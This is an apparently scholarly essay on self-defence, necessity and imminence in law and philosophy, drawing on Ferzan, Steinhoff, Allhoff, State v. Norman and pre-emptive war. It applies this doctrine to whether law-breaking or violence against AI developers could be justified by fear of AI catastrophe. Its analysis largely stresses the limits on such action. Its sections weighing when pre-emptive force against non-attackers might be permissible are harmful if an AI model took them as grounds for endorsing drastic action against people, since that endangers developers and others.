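# Imminence, necessity and the moral limits of acting against speculative AI catastrophe

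## The rules on defending others and on necessity

Criminal law forbids injuring people, trespassing and damaging property, and ordinary morality forbids much the same things. Both make exceptions for someone who acts to stop something worse. Under *defence of others*, a person may use force against an attacker to protect a third person. Under the *necessity defence*, which American lawyers also call choice of evils, a defendant may escape conviction because he committed the crime to prevent a greater harm. Judges and legislators developed both exceptions with emergencies in mind, such as assaults, fires and ships about to collide. Some people now fear a very different kind of harm, a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether either exception could cover what they do to prevent it depends on conditions that are easiest to see in a small case.

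### One stabbing, with the facts changed

A man sees a stranger kneel over a woman and raise a knife. He kicks the stranger's arm hard enough to break it, and the woman gets away. Apart from strict pacifists, nearly everyone accepts that such force can be morally and legally permissible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021).

Now suppose that the woman had started it. She drew the knife, the stranger took it from her, and he is still fighting for his life when the kick lands. The man has broken the arm of someone who was defending himself. Philosophers explain the difference through *liability to defensive harm*, the idea that a person responsible for an unjust threat loses his claim not to suffer the harm that would avert it. In this version the stranger has grounds for complaint and a claim to compensation, which he lacked when he was the attacker.

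Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable to defensive harm. The standard test case is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian destroys the car with her inside. On one account, she is not liable because she did nothing blameworthy. Jeff McMahan, who bases liability on moral responsibility, argues that she is liable because she knowingly chose a risky activity that went wrong. The disagreement matters for anyone accused of imposing a risk in good faith, including AI developers.

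The man may also have had no way of knowing who started the fight. Under the older common law, he could use force to defend the woman only if she had the right to use it herself. Most American states now require only that force reasonably appeared justifiable, according to a criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

Suppose a stranger has told friends that he will stab a woman next month, and a man breaks the stranger's arm today to stop him. The orthodox doctrine gives the man no defence, since it requires a reasonable belief that force is necessary against an imminent and unlawful attack. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), a law review article, argues against the imminence requirement. *Imminence* usually means that the threatened harm is about to happen, not merely expected later. In *Self-Defense and Imminence*, Uwe Steinhoff (2015) defends the requirement but applies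 it to the attack, not the injury. He imagines someone about to fire a painless ray gun that will do its victim no harm for ten years, and counts the attack as imminent even though the harm is not. On this version, a long delay before the damage does not by itself rule out defensive force, but somebody must already be attacking or visibly about to attack.

In the next variation the stranger is a coward, and the man knows that a shout would make the stranger run away. Kicking him now violates the *necessity condition*, the moral requirement that no less harmful option would avert the threat well enough. Only options the defender actually has count. A karate blow he never learned, or a way out he had no reason to know about, does not make his kick unnecessary.

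Necessity is harder to judge when the milder option might fail. If killing an attacker gives the victim a 0.9 chance of survival and breaking his arm gives a 0.1 chance, killing looks necessary. If breaking his arm gives a 0.7 chance, killing may no longer be necessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Steinhoff, by contrast, allows the victim of a culpable attack to use lethal force that makes survival nearly certain even when a taser would give a 99% chance, because he sees no reason why an innocent person should bear any extra risk for the aggressor's benefit. He limits this permission to imminent attacks.

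In a final variation, the stranger has no knife and means only to slap the woman, and the only way to stop him is to push him under a train. The push is necessary to prevent the slap, but it is plainly wrong because it fails *proportionality*, the requirement that the harm done not be excessive compared with the harm averted. In Steinhoff's example of a thief, necessity rules out killing her if knocking her out would stop her just as safely and effectively, while proportionality determines whether anyone may kill to prevent a theft at all.

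*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) lists four conditions for justified self-defense that philosophers generally accept: an unjustified threat, some ground for preferring the defender's interests to the target's, proportionality and necessity. Imminence is not among them. It is most firmly established in law, and much of the argument about acting early concerns whether it adds anything to the other conditions.

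### Harm to someone who threatens nobody

The most important variation on the story is one in which the knife is real, the attack is under way, and the only way to reach the woman is down a narrow staircase where an old man is standing. The rescuer shoves him aside and breaks his hip. Defence of others justifies the kick to the attacker but not the shove, because the old man attacked no one. To justify the shove, the rescuer has to argue that he chose the lesser evil, which the law calls the necessity defence.

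The moral standard also changes, because the rescuer overrides a right against injury that the old man still has. The harm averted must therefore be much greater than the harm caused, and many people also think the old man is owed compensation. McMahan calls the test for harming people who are liable to some harm *narrow* proportionality, and the test for harming people who are not liable *wide* proportionality. The wide test is much stricter. If a gang is trying to kill one innocent person, it seems proportionate to kill several of the gang to save her, but a rescuer would have to save considerably more than one person to justify killing someone uninvolved. Whether the harm is justified therefore depends heavily on whether the person who suffers it counts as an attacker or a bystander, and settling that is the hardest step in the argument.

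The necessity condition is easily confused with the necessity defence. The condition limits defensive harm of every kind. The defence is a complete answer to a criminal charge, and necessity is one of its several requirements. A man who burns down a barn because that is the only way to save his hat has done what was necessary to save it, but he has no necessity defence because the barn is worth more than the hat.

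### Justification and excuse

In law, a defendant who pleads a *justification* claims that the act was right, all things considered, while one who pleads an *excuse* admits that it was not but asks for understanding. John Gardner's *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law* starts from the question of why you hit someone. If he was strangling you, the blow was justifiable. If he had been provoking you all afternoon and you lost your temper, the blow was wrong but understandable, and you have an excuse at best.

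Defence of others is a justification, but necessity is harder to classify. In Gardner's example, a fire engine runs a red light on the way to a fire and causes a serious accident. The driver might claim that he acted rightly given the emergency, or only that he acted as people do under pressure, and legal systems may differ over which. If the defence exists because people sometimes do right by choosing the lesser evil, judges should develop it by comparing evils; if it exists because people give way under pressure, they should consider the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives this as one reason to distinguish justifications from excuses.

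Duress is the usual model of an excuse. In *United States v. Contento-Pachon*, a cocaine-smuggling case, a federal appeals court listed its elements as an immediate threat of death or serious injury, a well-grounded fear that the threat will be carried out, and no reasonable chance of escape. Someone who breaks the law for a cause after months of reflection can hardly plead that he gave in to that sort of pressure, so he has to claim that his act was justified.

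An acquittal on grounds of necessity may not settle whether the defendant acted morally. Theorists commonly hold that justifiable conduct is not wrongful, but Berman (2003) disagrees. In *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, he argues that, for the purposes of criminal law, a justified act is simply not a crime, while an excused defendant has committed a crime for which the state may not punish him.

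### The two defences side by side

American law students learn these defences from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, adopted the Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. The Code has no legal force of its own, but by the Institute's count it had influenced 34 state codes to some degree by 1983.

| | Defence of others | Necessity defence |
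|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | The attacker | Anyone, including people who threaten nobody |
| Usual common-law elements | An unprovoked, imminent attack on a third person; a reasonable belief that force is necessary; a reasonable degree of force | An imminent harm; no legal alternative; a harm avoided that is greater than the harm caused |
| Model Penal Code | Sections 3.04 and 3.05: force must be "immediately necessary" against unlawful force "on the present occasion" | Section 3.02: conduct must be "necessary to avoid a harm or evil" greater than the one the offence exists to prevent |
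| Killing | Only against death, serious injury, kidnapping or rape | Traditionally no defence to murder; the Code has no express bar |

A *legal alternative* is a lawful way of averting the harm, and its availability normally defeats a necessity defence.

Section 3.05 lets a person protect someone else on roughly the terms on which he could protect himself under section 3.04. He must believe that his intervention is necessary, and the person he protects must, on the facts as he believes them, be entitled to use the same force. If she would have to retreat before using deadly force to defend herself, and he knows that she could reach complete safety by retreating, he must try to get her to do so before he uses force. The phrase "immediately necessary" describes the force rather than the attack, which leaves a little room to act before the attack begins, but the phrase "on the present occasion"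 removes most of that room.

Section 3.02 does not mention time. A defendant has to believe that his conduct is necessary, and the harm he avoids has to be the greater one. The justification is unavailable if another law deals with the specific situation or if a legislative purpose to exclude it plainly appears. On a natural reading, the first of these provisos means that someone who used force against a supposed attacker too early to satisfy section 3.05 could not justify the act as a choice of evils instead, because the Code already has a rule for force against attackers.

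If a defendant honestly but mistakenly believed he had to act, and was reckless or negligent in reaching that belief, he loses the justification for any offence that requires no more than recklessness or negligence. Even a successful plea does not protect him from a civil suit by the people he harmed.

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code is the most favourable text in American criminal law for anyone hoping to act early on a distant danger, but it has almost no legal force. Michael Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, that the states with one restrict it heavily, and that the Code's version is "bad law almost everywhere". Hawaii's *Choice of evils* section, for example, follows the Code almost word for word but requires the harm to be "imminent". The defence is on even weaker footing in federal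 court. In *U.S. v Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative*, a case about marijuana for patients, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether federal judges may ever recognise a necessity defence that no statute provides.

### Who decides

Under the Model Penal Code, the judge or jury weighs the evils, and the defendant's own weighing is not binding. *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022) points out that the drafters never resolved whether the judge or the jury should do this.

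A jury considers a defence only if the judge finds enough evidence to support it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bailey* (1980). Four inmates escaped from the District of Columbia jail in August 1976 and stayed free for between one and three and a half months. They wanted to tell their juries about fires, beatings and death threats inside. The trial judge instructed one jury to disregard that evidence and kept it from the other, because none of the four had adequate evidence of a genuine effort to surrender after escaping. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that if the testimony on one element of a defence would be insufficient even if the jury believed it, the court need not hear testimony on the other elements. The majority reasoned that otherwise every escape trial would become a hearing on the state of federal prisons.

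Prosecutors can ask a judge before trial to keep evidence of necessity or duress from the jury. When the government did this in *United States v. Lopez* (1987), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, each defendant had to respond with a written offer of proof, a preview of what the evidence would show. In *United States v. Contento-Pachon*, the appeals court reversed a trial judge who had excluded the defendant's duress evidence, noting that finding facts is usually the jury's job. But judges can still exclude such evidence, and have done so against climate protesters. A defendant with strong evidence that the danger was large may never present it to the jury if he has no evidence that he lacked a lawful alternative.

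Once the defence does get in, the burden favours the defendant. Under the Code the prosecution must then disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Three kinds of response to a feared catastrophe

A person convinced that AI may cause a catastrophe can respond in several ways, which these rules treat very differently. *Lawful campaigning* includes lobbying, litigation, and strikes and marches within the law. It needs no defence, and its availability may defeat a plea of necessity by anyone who goes further, because they had a legal alternative. *Non-violent law-breaking* covers offences such as trespass or obstruction that neither injure nor endanger anyone. The people it affects are often not attacking anybody, so necessity is the natural defence. *Violence* means force against people, or acts that endanger them. It must either qualify as defence of others, which requires an attacker and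 an attack, or rely on necessity to justify harming people who are not liable to be harmed, and necessity is traditionally no defence to murder.

The last two are both *drastic action*, meaning law-breaking or violence meant to stop a feared harm. An argument that supports sitting down in a company's doorway may give no support to hurting the people who work there.

Unlike the man in the street, who saw a knife, someone who fears AI catastrophe faces a *speculative risk*, a possible harm whose probability is estimated from arguments and forecasts rather than a record of similar events. He may put that probability at one in a hundred or one in two, and the harm may be the death of everyone. It may be years away, and the people he thinks are causing it may sincerely believe they are preventing it. What do rules designed for cases like the knife imply for him?

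## The view that force may answer only an imminent attack

The strictest view is that a person may not use force against anyone who is not attacking or visibly about to attack. No forecast of harm is enough, however grave the harm or good the forecast. Critics treat imminence as a rough sign that force is necessary, which a defender may disregard if he can show necessity in another way. Proponents of the strict view think imminence matters for its own sake, though for quite different reasons. The dispute is about violence against supposed attackers, not non-violent law-breaking.

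### Defence as an answer to aggression

In *Defending Imminence* (2004), the legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan takes seriously the complaint that victims should not have to wait for an attack that is sure to come if they will be helpless by then. The Bush administration made this argument about Iraq, and lawyers have made it on behalf of battered women who killed sleeping abusers. Ferzan replies that the complaint is based only on what the defender needs, which cannot distinguish self-defense from other ways of surviving at someone else's expense.

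Ferzan illustrates this with *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English case about four sailors in a lifeboat who had eaten almost nothing for twenty days. Dudley and Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was already close to death, and the survivors ate him. The court rejected necessity as a defence to murder and noted that Parker had threatened nobody. Ferzan then changes the facts so that Parker blames Dudley for their plight and lunges at him with a knife. In that case, she argues, Dudley may kill him. Dudley believes he must kill to stay alive in both versions, but Parker attacks him only in the second.

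The law on compensation makes the same distinction. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a shipowner who kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a storm had to pay for the damage to the dock. A defender who kills an attacker owes the attacker's family nothing.

Ferzan argues that if necessity alone justified defensive force, a person could become a lawful target before he had done or even intended anything wrong. Suppose B is having an affair with the wife of his friend A, who is jealous, always carries a gun and draws much faster than B. B reasonably believes that she will confess one day, that A will then try to kill him, and that he will have no chance against A. B can defend himself effectively only if he acts now, while A knows nothing and wishes him no harm, but it is hard to believe that B may shoot him.

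In Ferzan's numerical version, there is a 30% chance today that A will try to kill B, and B would have a 70% chance of defending himself successfully if he acted at once. Later, the chance of an attack rises to 70% and B's chance of defending himself falls to 30%. A rule that let B act as early as effective defence requires would let him kill A today to improve his own odds, even though A will probably never attack him.

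A person can be dangerous without being an attacker. Two people trapped in a cave with little oxygen endanger each other just by breathing. For Ferzan, even a hostile intention does not make someone an attacker, because a newly formed intention is hard to tell from a passing wish, may depend on conditions that never arise, and remains under the person's control. McMahan disagrees, arguing that merely forming the intention to murder someone can make a person liable to defensive harm, since it raises the victim's risk of death and the harm should fall on the person who wrongly raised that risk.

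All these cases lack an act. Ferzan calls imminence the *actus reus* of aggression, the criminal lawyer's term for the conduct a crime requires in addition to a guilty mind. She compares it with the law of attempts, where wanting a man dead is not enough for attempted murder. The common-law test requires the defendant to come dangerously close to killing him, and the Model Penal Code requires a substantial step towards doing so. Under the Code, the step mainly confirms that the intention is real. In self-defence, Ferzan argues, the attacker's act "starts it", and the other person's force counts as defence only because the attacker has done so.

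Without the requirement of an imminent attack, two hostile and well-armed countries would each have a right of self-defence against the other, and nobody could say which was the aggressor. Ferzan mentions India and Pakistan, and asks whether the Soviet Union could have struck the United States on the same reasoning. She also insists that self-defence is not punishment, so a person's past cruelty cannot justify force in place of a present attack. Using force against someone who has not yet attacked would therefore harm him only for what he might do.

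The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson devised a case in which this view seems to give the wrong answer. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. The view seems to require the captive to wait until the last day. Ferzan says that the captive may act on the first morning, because the kidnapping is already an attack. He could use deadly force to escape even from a kidnapper who had promised to free him for a ransom.

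McMahan, discussing a similar case, objects that a short captivity would not justify killing, so the threat to kill later must be part of the justification. Steinhoff agrees, because the seriousness of an attack depends partly on the harm it threatens. But he denies that the same threat would justify the same force if the victim were not already captive.

Robert Schopp's desert example is a harder case for Ferzan. Two hikers are on a ten-day crossing, and one has repeatedly tried to kill the other. Both are almost out of water. The victim has sprained an ankle, and the would-be killer overtakes him, holding a box of rat poison and vowing to poison the next water hole after filling his own canteen. The victim's only chance to stop him is now. Ferzan accepts that the victim may do so, and admits that the imminence requirement is sometimes too restrictive. She counts the vow, the earlier attempts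 and the present ability to do harm, taken together, as aggression.

With that concession, her argument supports a different rule, that the target must have *done* something aggressive. An imminent attack is the clearest example, and she allows that it may be hard to say how far the target must have gone. To satisfy that rule, anyone who proposed to use force against AI developers would have to point to the developers' conduct. Being very afraid or having little time left would not help.

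### Two justifications in German law

Steinhoff holds that force against a distant threat can be permissible, but that it needs a different justification with stricter conditions. He takes this idea from German criminal law.

Section 32 of the German criminal code covers self-defence (*Notwehr*), including the defence of others, against a present, unlawful attack. *Die Notwehr* (Stemler, 2010), an article for law students, calls it the strongest justification in German criminal law. According to a teaching outline from TU Dresden, the defender must use the mildest means available but need not show that what he protects is worth more than what he injures. There are exceptions for gross disproportion, trivial attacks, attacks that the defender provoked, and attackers who are plainly children or very drunk.

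Section 34 covers justifying emergency (*rechtfertigender Notstand*). It requires a present danger, which need not be an attack, and a weighing of the interests on both sides. German climate protesters have invoked it. German lawyers distinguish an *aggressive* emergency, in which someone harms an uninvolved person, from a *defensive* emergency, in which he harms the person who poses the danger. Steinhoff places force against a future attacker in the defensive category.

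He illustrates the difference with two would-be murderers. Carl walks towards his victim, shouting that he is going to kill him, and points a gun at him from seven steps away. Shooting Carl will almost certainly stop him, while a taser would work nine times in ten. Dave plans to murder his victim in two weeks and has bought a gun to do it. The victim has learned of this from a reliable source. Killing Dave in his sleep will almost certainly prevent the murder, while holding him until the authorities arrive would work nine times in ten.

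The odds are the same in both cases, but Steinhoff thinks that Carl's victim may shoot, whereas Dave's victim must accept some extra risk to spare him. If ten percentage points of extra risk are too much to ask, two or five might not be. Steinhoff also thinks that Dave, unlike Carl, may fight back if he wakes to find someone standing over him with a gun. This departs from the standard commentaries on section 34, which hold that people may not use force against a justified act.

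Another pair of cases involves a one-in-ten chance of death. Albert is aiming a ten-chambered revolver with one bullet at someone's head and is about to pull the trigger once, because a villain will kill him if he refuses. Benjamin has a brain implant that keeps him alive. If he ever intends a murder, even for a moment, the implant has a 10% chance of making him kill somebody weeks later. It has just beeped to show that he formed such an intention, and the only way to remove the risk is to kill him now. Steinhoff thinks that Albert's victim may kill him, but that nobody may kill Benjamin, who could permissibly use lethal force to resist.

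The two cases are weaker evidence than they seem because they differ in more than timing. Albert, unlike Benjamin, deliberately puts a particular person at risk. Still, anyone who shares Steinhoff's reaction must accept that the probability of death alone does not settle whether lethal force is permissible.

Steinhoff thinks imminence matters as a precaution, because a defender can always be wrong about who is dangerous. People who are already drawing a gun seldom stop, and he cites psychological research suggesting that action at that stage becomes almost automatic. People who plan a murder weeks ahead are far more likely to reconsider, and others may be able to talk them out of it or call the police. A person under attack also has no time for careful calculation. Steinhoff argues that defenders will injure fewer innocent people if the law reserves its most permissive standard for imminent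 attacks.

McMahan asks why a wholly innocent person should have to bear a 10% risk of being murdered so that the person who wrongly created it can go unharmed. Steinhoff answers that the imminence restriction may exist to protect other innocent people, whom frightened defenders would mistake for murderers.

A victim may be able to stop an attack only while it is still a plan. Steinhoff says that the emergency justification may cover such a victim, and that in an extreme case it may permit as much force as self-defence would. Similarly, a driver rushing someone to hospital may justifiably exceed the speed limit, though the limit remains valid. But both the driver and the victim have to think harder about milder options than someone under attack does.

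Defensive emergency is an attractive solution where the law provides it, but American law has no equivalent, and the Model Penal Code's choice of evils defense probably cannot take its place. The imminence requirement would therefore be much harsher in an American court than in Steinhoff's theory.

His reason for requiring imminence is also closer to the critics' position than he suggests, because timing matters to him largely for what it normally indicates about the danger and the alternatives. When he considers what would follow if Carl and Dave were equally likely to carry out their plans, he answers that nobody in real life knows such probabilities. That is a good reason for a firm rule, and a better one the more speculative the forecast, but it is a weaker reason to think that imminence matters apart from the evidence it provides.

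### Private force and public protection

Other writers defend the imminence requirement by asking who should deal with a threat. Citizens normally leave force to the police and the courts. George Fletcher, a criminal law theorist, argues that this arrangement fails when danger is imminent. The police can no longer intervene, the legislature can no longer judge reliably whose interests should prevail, and the individual regains the right to protect himself.

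In *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self Defense Used as Justifications*, a 2002 FindLaw column, Fletcher contrasts two defendants who kill a loan shark. The first kills a loan shark who has threatened to kill him in two weeks if he does not pay. This defendant had time to go to the police, and he will be convicted. The second kills a loan shark who has come to his house, pointed a gun at him and told him to say his prayers, and he may be acquitted.

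Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law* (2009), likewise holds that people may use private force only when institutional protection is absent. Bakircioglu rejects the view, held by some theorists, that the defender stands in for the police and upholds public order as well as his own safety. Police officers, Bakircioglu argues, have experience in containing violence and deter it by their presence, so they might have stopped the attacker with less force or none. The defender may only ward off the attack in front of him. On this account, a catastrophe that is still years away is a matter for governments, since they have time to act.

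Robinson's leaking ship is the standard objection to this view. Soon after leaving port on a long voyage, the crew discovers a slow leak that will capsize the ship within two days. The captain unreasonably refuses to turn back. By the time the danger is imminent, the ship will be too far out for the crew to have much chance of survival. The question is whether they may mutiny while still near the shore.

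Bakircioglu replies that the state is primarily responsible for dealing with a danger at this early stage, and that individuals must not take the law into their own hands if the state can avert it. This does not resolve the difficulty, because if no official can act before the ship is out of reach, the account seems to let the crew mutiny before the danger is imminent.

Ferzan makes much the same criticism of Fletcher. If the private right depends on the state's inability to help, it should extend to people whom the police have repeatedly failed to protect, whether or not an attack is imminent. She concludes that Fletcher's argument is really about necessity. Benjamin Zipursky, a legal scholar she cites, says that Fletcher has explained why force should be lawful when danger is imminent, which few people doubt, but not why it should be unlawful when danger is not imminent.

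So the political account gives a good reason not to pre-empt institutions that can act, but much less guidance on what people may do when institutions fail. Someone who thinks governments are neglecting the danger from AI will say these institutions have failed. But a government that has heard a warning and rejected it is not in the same position as one that cannot act in time.

### States that strike first

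International lawyers have had the same argument about wars. In 1837 British forces boarded the *Caroline*, a ship said to be supplying rebels in Canada, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He used the formula in 1841 and again in a letter to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, on 6 August 1842.

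The Nuremberg tribunal later relied on this formula in finding that Germany had not invaded Norway to forestall an imminent Allied landing, as Lubell (2014) recounts in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*. The United Nations Charter made the formula's status less certain, because Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait for the attack, while others think the older right to forestall an imminent one survives. In 2004 a high-level panel reporting to the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the response was proportionate. The panel's example of a threat that is not imminent was a state acquiring, allegedly with hostile intent, the capability to make nuclear weapons.

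Two Israeli operations show how governments have applied the distinction. In 1967, after Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping and massed troops on the border, Israel struck first, and most states did not condemn it. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Britain said there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity for it.

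The American national security strategy of 2002 set out to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and hostile states that might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. The United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an enemy's attack. Ferzan argues that this abandons imminence, since an enemy with such weapons may use them at once, in several months or never.

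The self-defence argument for invading Iraq in March 2003 rested on the claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and hostile intentions towards the United States, and that this would justify an attack. The first claim proved false. Ferzan also rejects the second, because Iraq had not aggressed against the United States, so the war would not have been self-defence even if the weapons had existed. She adds that their absence might not matter if necessity were the only test. President Bush later argued that Saddam Hussein would have been a danger if he had acquired weapons. If the only chance to stop him came before he had them, attacking then would have passed that test.

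The obvious objection is that waiting until an enemy is about to launch a nuclear or biological weapon may mean acting too late. Bakircioglu answers that any state could say this of a rival, and that in practice the strongest states would benefit. North Korea's foreign ministry quickly said that the United States had no exclusive right to pre-emptive attack.

Some people argue that a small war now will kill fewer people than a nuclear war later. Ferzan replies that they are claiming that saving more lives justifies overriding the rights of the people they will kill, which is different from claiming self-defence. Ferzan would accept that claim only in cases of extreme necessity. Much the same could be said to anyone who proposes violence now to prevent a far larger loss of life from AI.

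Some lawyers propose a compromise in which the graver the threatened attack, the less imminent it has to be. Lubell doubts that anyone could apply it consistently. One version lets a state strike in the last window of opportunity, while striking would still work. When that window closes depends on whether the state is trying to stop the enemy from acquiring a weapon, planning to use it or preparing a particular attack. Lubell also points out that writers who defend anticipatory force usually have a devastating blow in mind. That could be a reason to allow such force only against catastrophic attacks, rather than to relax the imminence requirement.

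The most helpful legal authority for someone worried about a distant catastrophe is the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), between Hungary and Slovakia, which did not concern the use of force. The International Court of Justice said that a far-off peril might count as imminent once it was certain and inevitable. Lubell cautions against applying this to self-defence. The court was considering an environmental danger that scientists could assess, and did not have to guess what another party would decide.

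## The view that imminence is only evidence of necessity

In 1984 Paul Robinson wrote that if a victim could not avoid the harm after waiting until the last moment, the principle of self-defence must let him act "as early as is required to defend himself effectively". On this view, how early a victim may act depends on his opportunities to defend himself, not on how close the attack is.

In Robinson's example, a kidnapper plans to kill his captive in a week and brings him breakfast each morning. The captive could fight back at any breakfast, so he might sensibly wait a few days in the hope of rescue. But suppose he learns that the kidnapper will stop coming after the third morning and will return on the seventh day with two armed friends. The third breakfast is then his last opportunity to fight back, four days before the killing. If he had to wait until the killing was imminent, he could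 not use his right of self-defence.

Ferzan can let this captive act because the kidnapper is already an aggressor. A better test is a case in which the attack has not begun. The commentary to the Model Penal Code mentions an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements, and the philosopher Fritz Allhoff builds on this example in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*. Albert is in a cell with no way out and nobody to call. Bertha is about to leave to gather twenty people to attack him. He has a pistol with one bullet, which would stop Bertha from leaving but would be no use against twenty attackers. Allhoff thinks it is permissible for Albert to shoot her. The Code's drafters chose the phrase "on the present occasion" over "imminent" to leave room for such cases, though few American jurisdictions have followed them.

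### Judy Norman

The argument has mostly concerned women who kill violent partners, and the case both sides discuss is the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *State v. Norman* (1989). Judy Norman and other witnesses described some twenty years of abuse by her husband, who beat her when he was drunk, burned her with cigarettes, forced her into prostitution and often threatened to kill her.

In June 1985 the violence grew worse. She told sheriff's deputies that he had been beating her all day. They said they could not arrest him without a warrant, and she answered that he would kill her if she had him arrested. Less than an hour later she took an overdose. The next day she went to a mental health centre to discuss pressing charges and having him committed for treatment, and he said he would cut her throat before anyone could reach him. When she went to apply for welfare benefits, he followed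 her into the office and made her come home. That night she shot him dead while he slept.

Prosecutors charged her with first-degree murder. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider self-defence, and the jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter. She was sentenced to six years in prison. The state's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, reasoning that a jury could see her husband's sleep as "a momentary hiatus in a continuous reign of terror". The state's Supreme Court restored the conviction.

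The majority held that no harm was about to happen when she fired, and that she had ample time to find other means of stopping the abuse. It also held that believing her husband would inevitably kill her one day was not the same as believing that death was imminent. The judges feared that a looser rule would make "homicidal self-help" a lawful solution to domestic violence, and perhaps the easiest one. But they defended the imminence requirement as a way of ensuring that people kill only when they have to, and its critics agree that this is its purpose. If so, the important question was whether she had any other way out.

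Justice Martin, dissenting in the Supreme Court of North Carolina, thought a jury could find that she had none. She had left before, and her husband had brought her back. The police and social services had not protected her. He compared her to a hostage and a prisoner of war, and argued that the next attack is always imminent for someone who never feels safe.

In the law review article *On Self-Defense, Imminence, and Women Who Kill Their Batterers*, Rosen (1993) argued that necessity is the principle and imminence a stand-in for it, so necessity should prevail when they conflict. Another article, *While Dangers Gather*, kept the imminence requirement but criticised courts for ignoring the months or years before the fatal blow.

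Judges have mostly changed whose point of view jurors must consider. A Missouri court, for example, told jurors to ask how an otherwise reasonable person with battered spouse syndrome would have seen the situation. The defendant must still have believed that an attack was imminent. The Maryland Appellate Blog's *Clear and Present Danger* (2017) reports that Maryland's highest court went further that year and allowed an abused wife who had hired a contract killer to argue *imperfect* self-defence, which can reduce murder to manslaughter. But in *State v. Grant*, the Supreme Court of North Carolina declined in a few lines to overrule *Norman* at the request of another woman with evidence of battered woman syndrome.

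Even a court that accepted Judy Norman's claim of self-defense would offer little support to someone acting on a speculative fear, because Norman was predicting that her husband would continue the abuse he had inflicted on her for twenty years.

### Is the requirement redundant?

Allhoff surveys the reasons for requiring imminence and argues that necessity already accounts for whatever is sound in them. The simplest reason is that early force may be unnecessary, because the attacker may change his mind or somebody may step in. Allhoff agrees, but says the necessity condition tests for exactly this.

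Courts also worry about licensing people to strike first. In *State v. Schroeder* (1978), a Nebraska prisoner owed $3,000 in gambling debts to a cellmate named Riggs, who had a reputation for violence and sexual assault. One night Riggs said that he might collect while Schroeder slept. Schroeder lay awake for some hours, then attacked Riggs while he was asleep. The court rejected his plea of self-defence, warning of "a very real danger" in legalising preventive assaults on the basis of threats alone. A dissenting judge said that nobody could be expected to stay awake every night. Allhoff thinks the plea should have failed instead because Schroeder did not ask the prison for help that night. The prison had apparently ignored an earlier request for a transfer, and Allhoff says that if Schroeder could have proved that asking again was hopeless, perhaps he should have won.

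*Ha v. State* (1995) was decided on the difference between inevitable and imminent harm. On an Alaskan fishing boat, Buu beat a fellow worker, Ha, then came back with a hammer, shouting that he would kill him. The next morning Ha went looking for Buu and shot him. Alaska's self-defence statute did not mention imminence, but the court found the requirement in the statutory definition of "force", and held that a reasonable fear of future harm does not entitle anyone to hunt down an enemy. Ha argued that his background and poor English made it useless to go to the police. Allhoff replies that Ha still had to try, so the shooting was unnecessary whatever the timing.

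Allhoff finds *Norman* the hardest of the three cases. Judy Norman could have walked out of the house, but she believed she could not escape her husband, and Allhoff is not sure that her self-defense claim should have failed.

These cases show that a court can reach the same verdict without mentioning imminence, but that is no reason to drop the requirement unless the requirement sometimes produces the wrong verdict. So Allhoff invents cases in which it does. In one, Albert is hiking in a remote area when Bertha, who has long wanted to kill him, finds him beside a pit. She has forgotten her gun, but she can push him in, and he will die of exposure two days later. In another, Denise is about to untether a colleague on a spacewalk, and his suit will keep him alive for two days. Allhoff thinks both victims may shoot first.

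Steinhoff would agree, because he asks whether the attack is imminent, and the push or the untethering is about to happen. Allhoff admits that this reading is plausible but prefers to ask when the victim would die. Their main disagreement is over the cell example, since Bertha is only leaving to find the attackers.

Ferzan also describes a man whose jealous friend does not yet know that he is having an affair with the friend's wife. Allhoff replies that killing the friend would rarely be necessary, because the lover could move to another state or get a restraining order. If no such option exists, Allhoff accepts that the lover may kill the friend, who has done nothing and intends nothing. Most people will probably find that harder to accept than any claim made in defence of imminence.

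### The aggressor's head start

Russell Christopher, in *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, compares the law to a Western in which the hero always waits for the villain to reach for his gun and still wins. Outside films, someone who has to let the aggressor start will survive only if he is much faster. Aggressors tend not to pick victims who are much faster than they are, so the imminence requirement gives the most protection to the people who need it least.

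Christopher would keep imminence only as evidence. An imminent attack suggests that defensive force is justified, and the absence of one suggests that it is not, but neither is conclusive. A man who puts a gun to your head and starts to pull the trigger is as imminent a threat as anyone could be, but the gun may be a toy or he may be about to lose his nerve. Christopher also imagines that Judy Norman decides not to shoot her sleeping husband, and that a second later he wakes and kills her with a gun from under his pillow. If he was an imminent threat during that second, he could have been one while he slept, and she lacked only proof.

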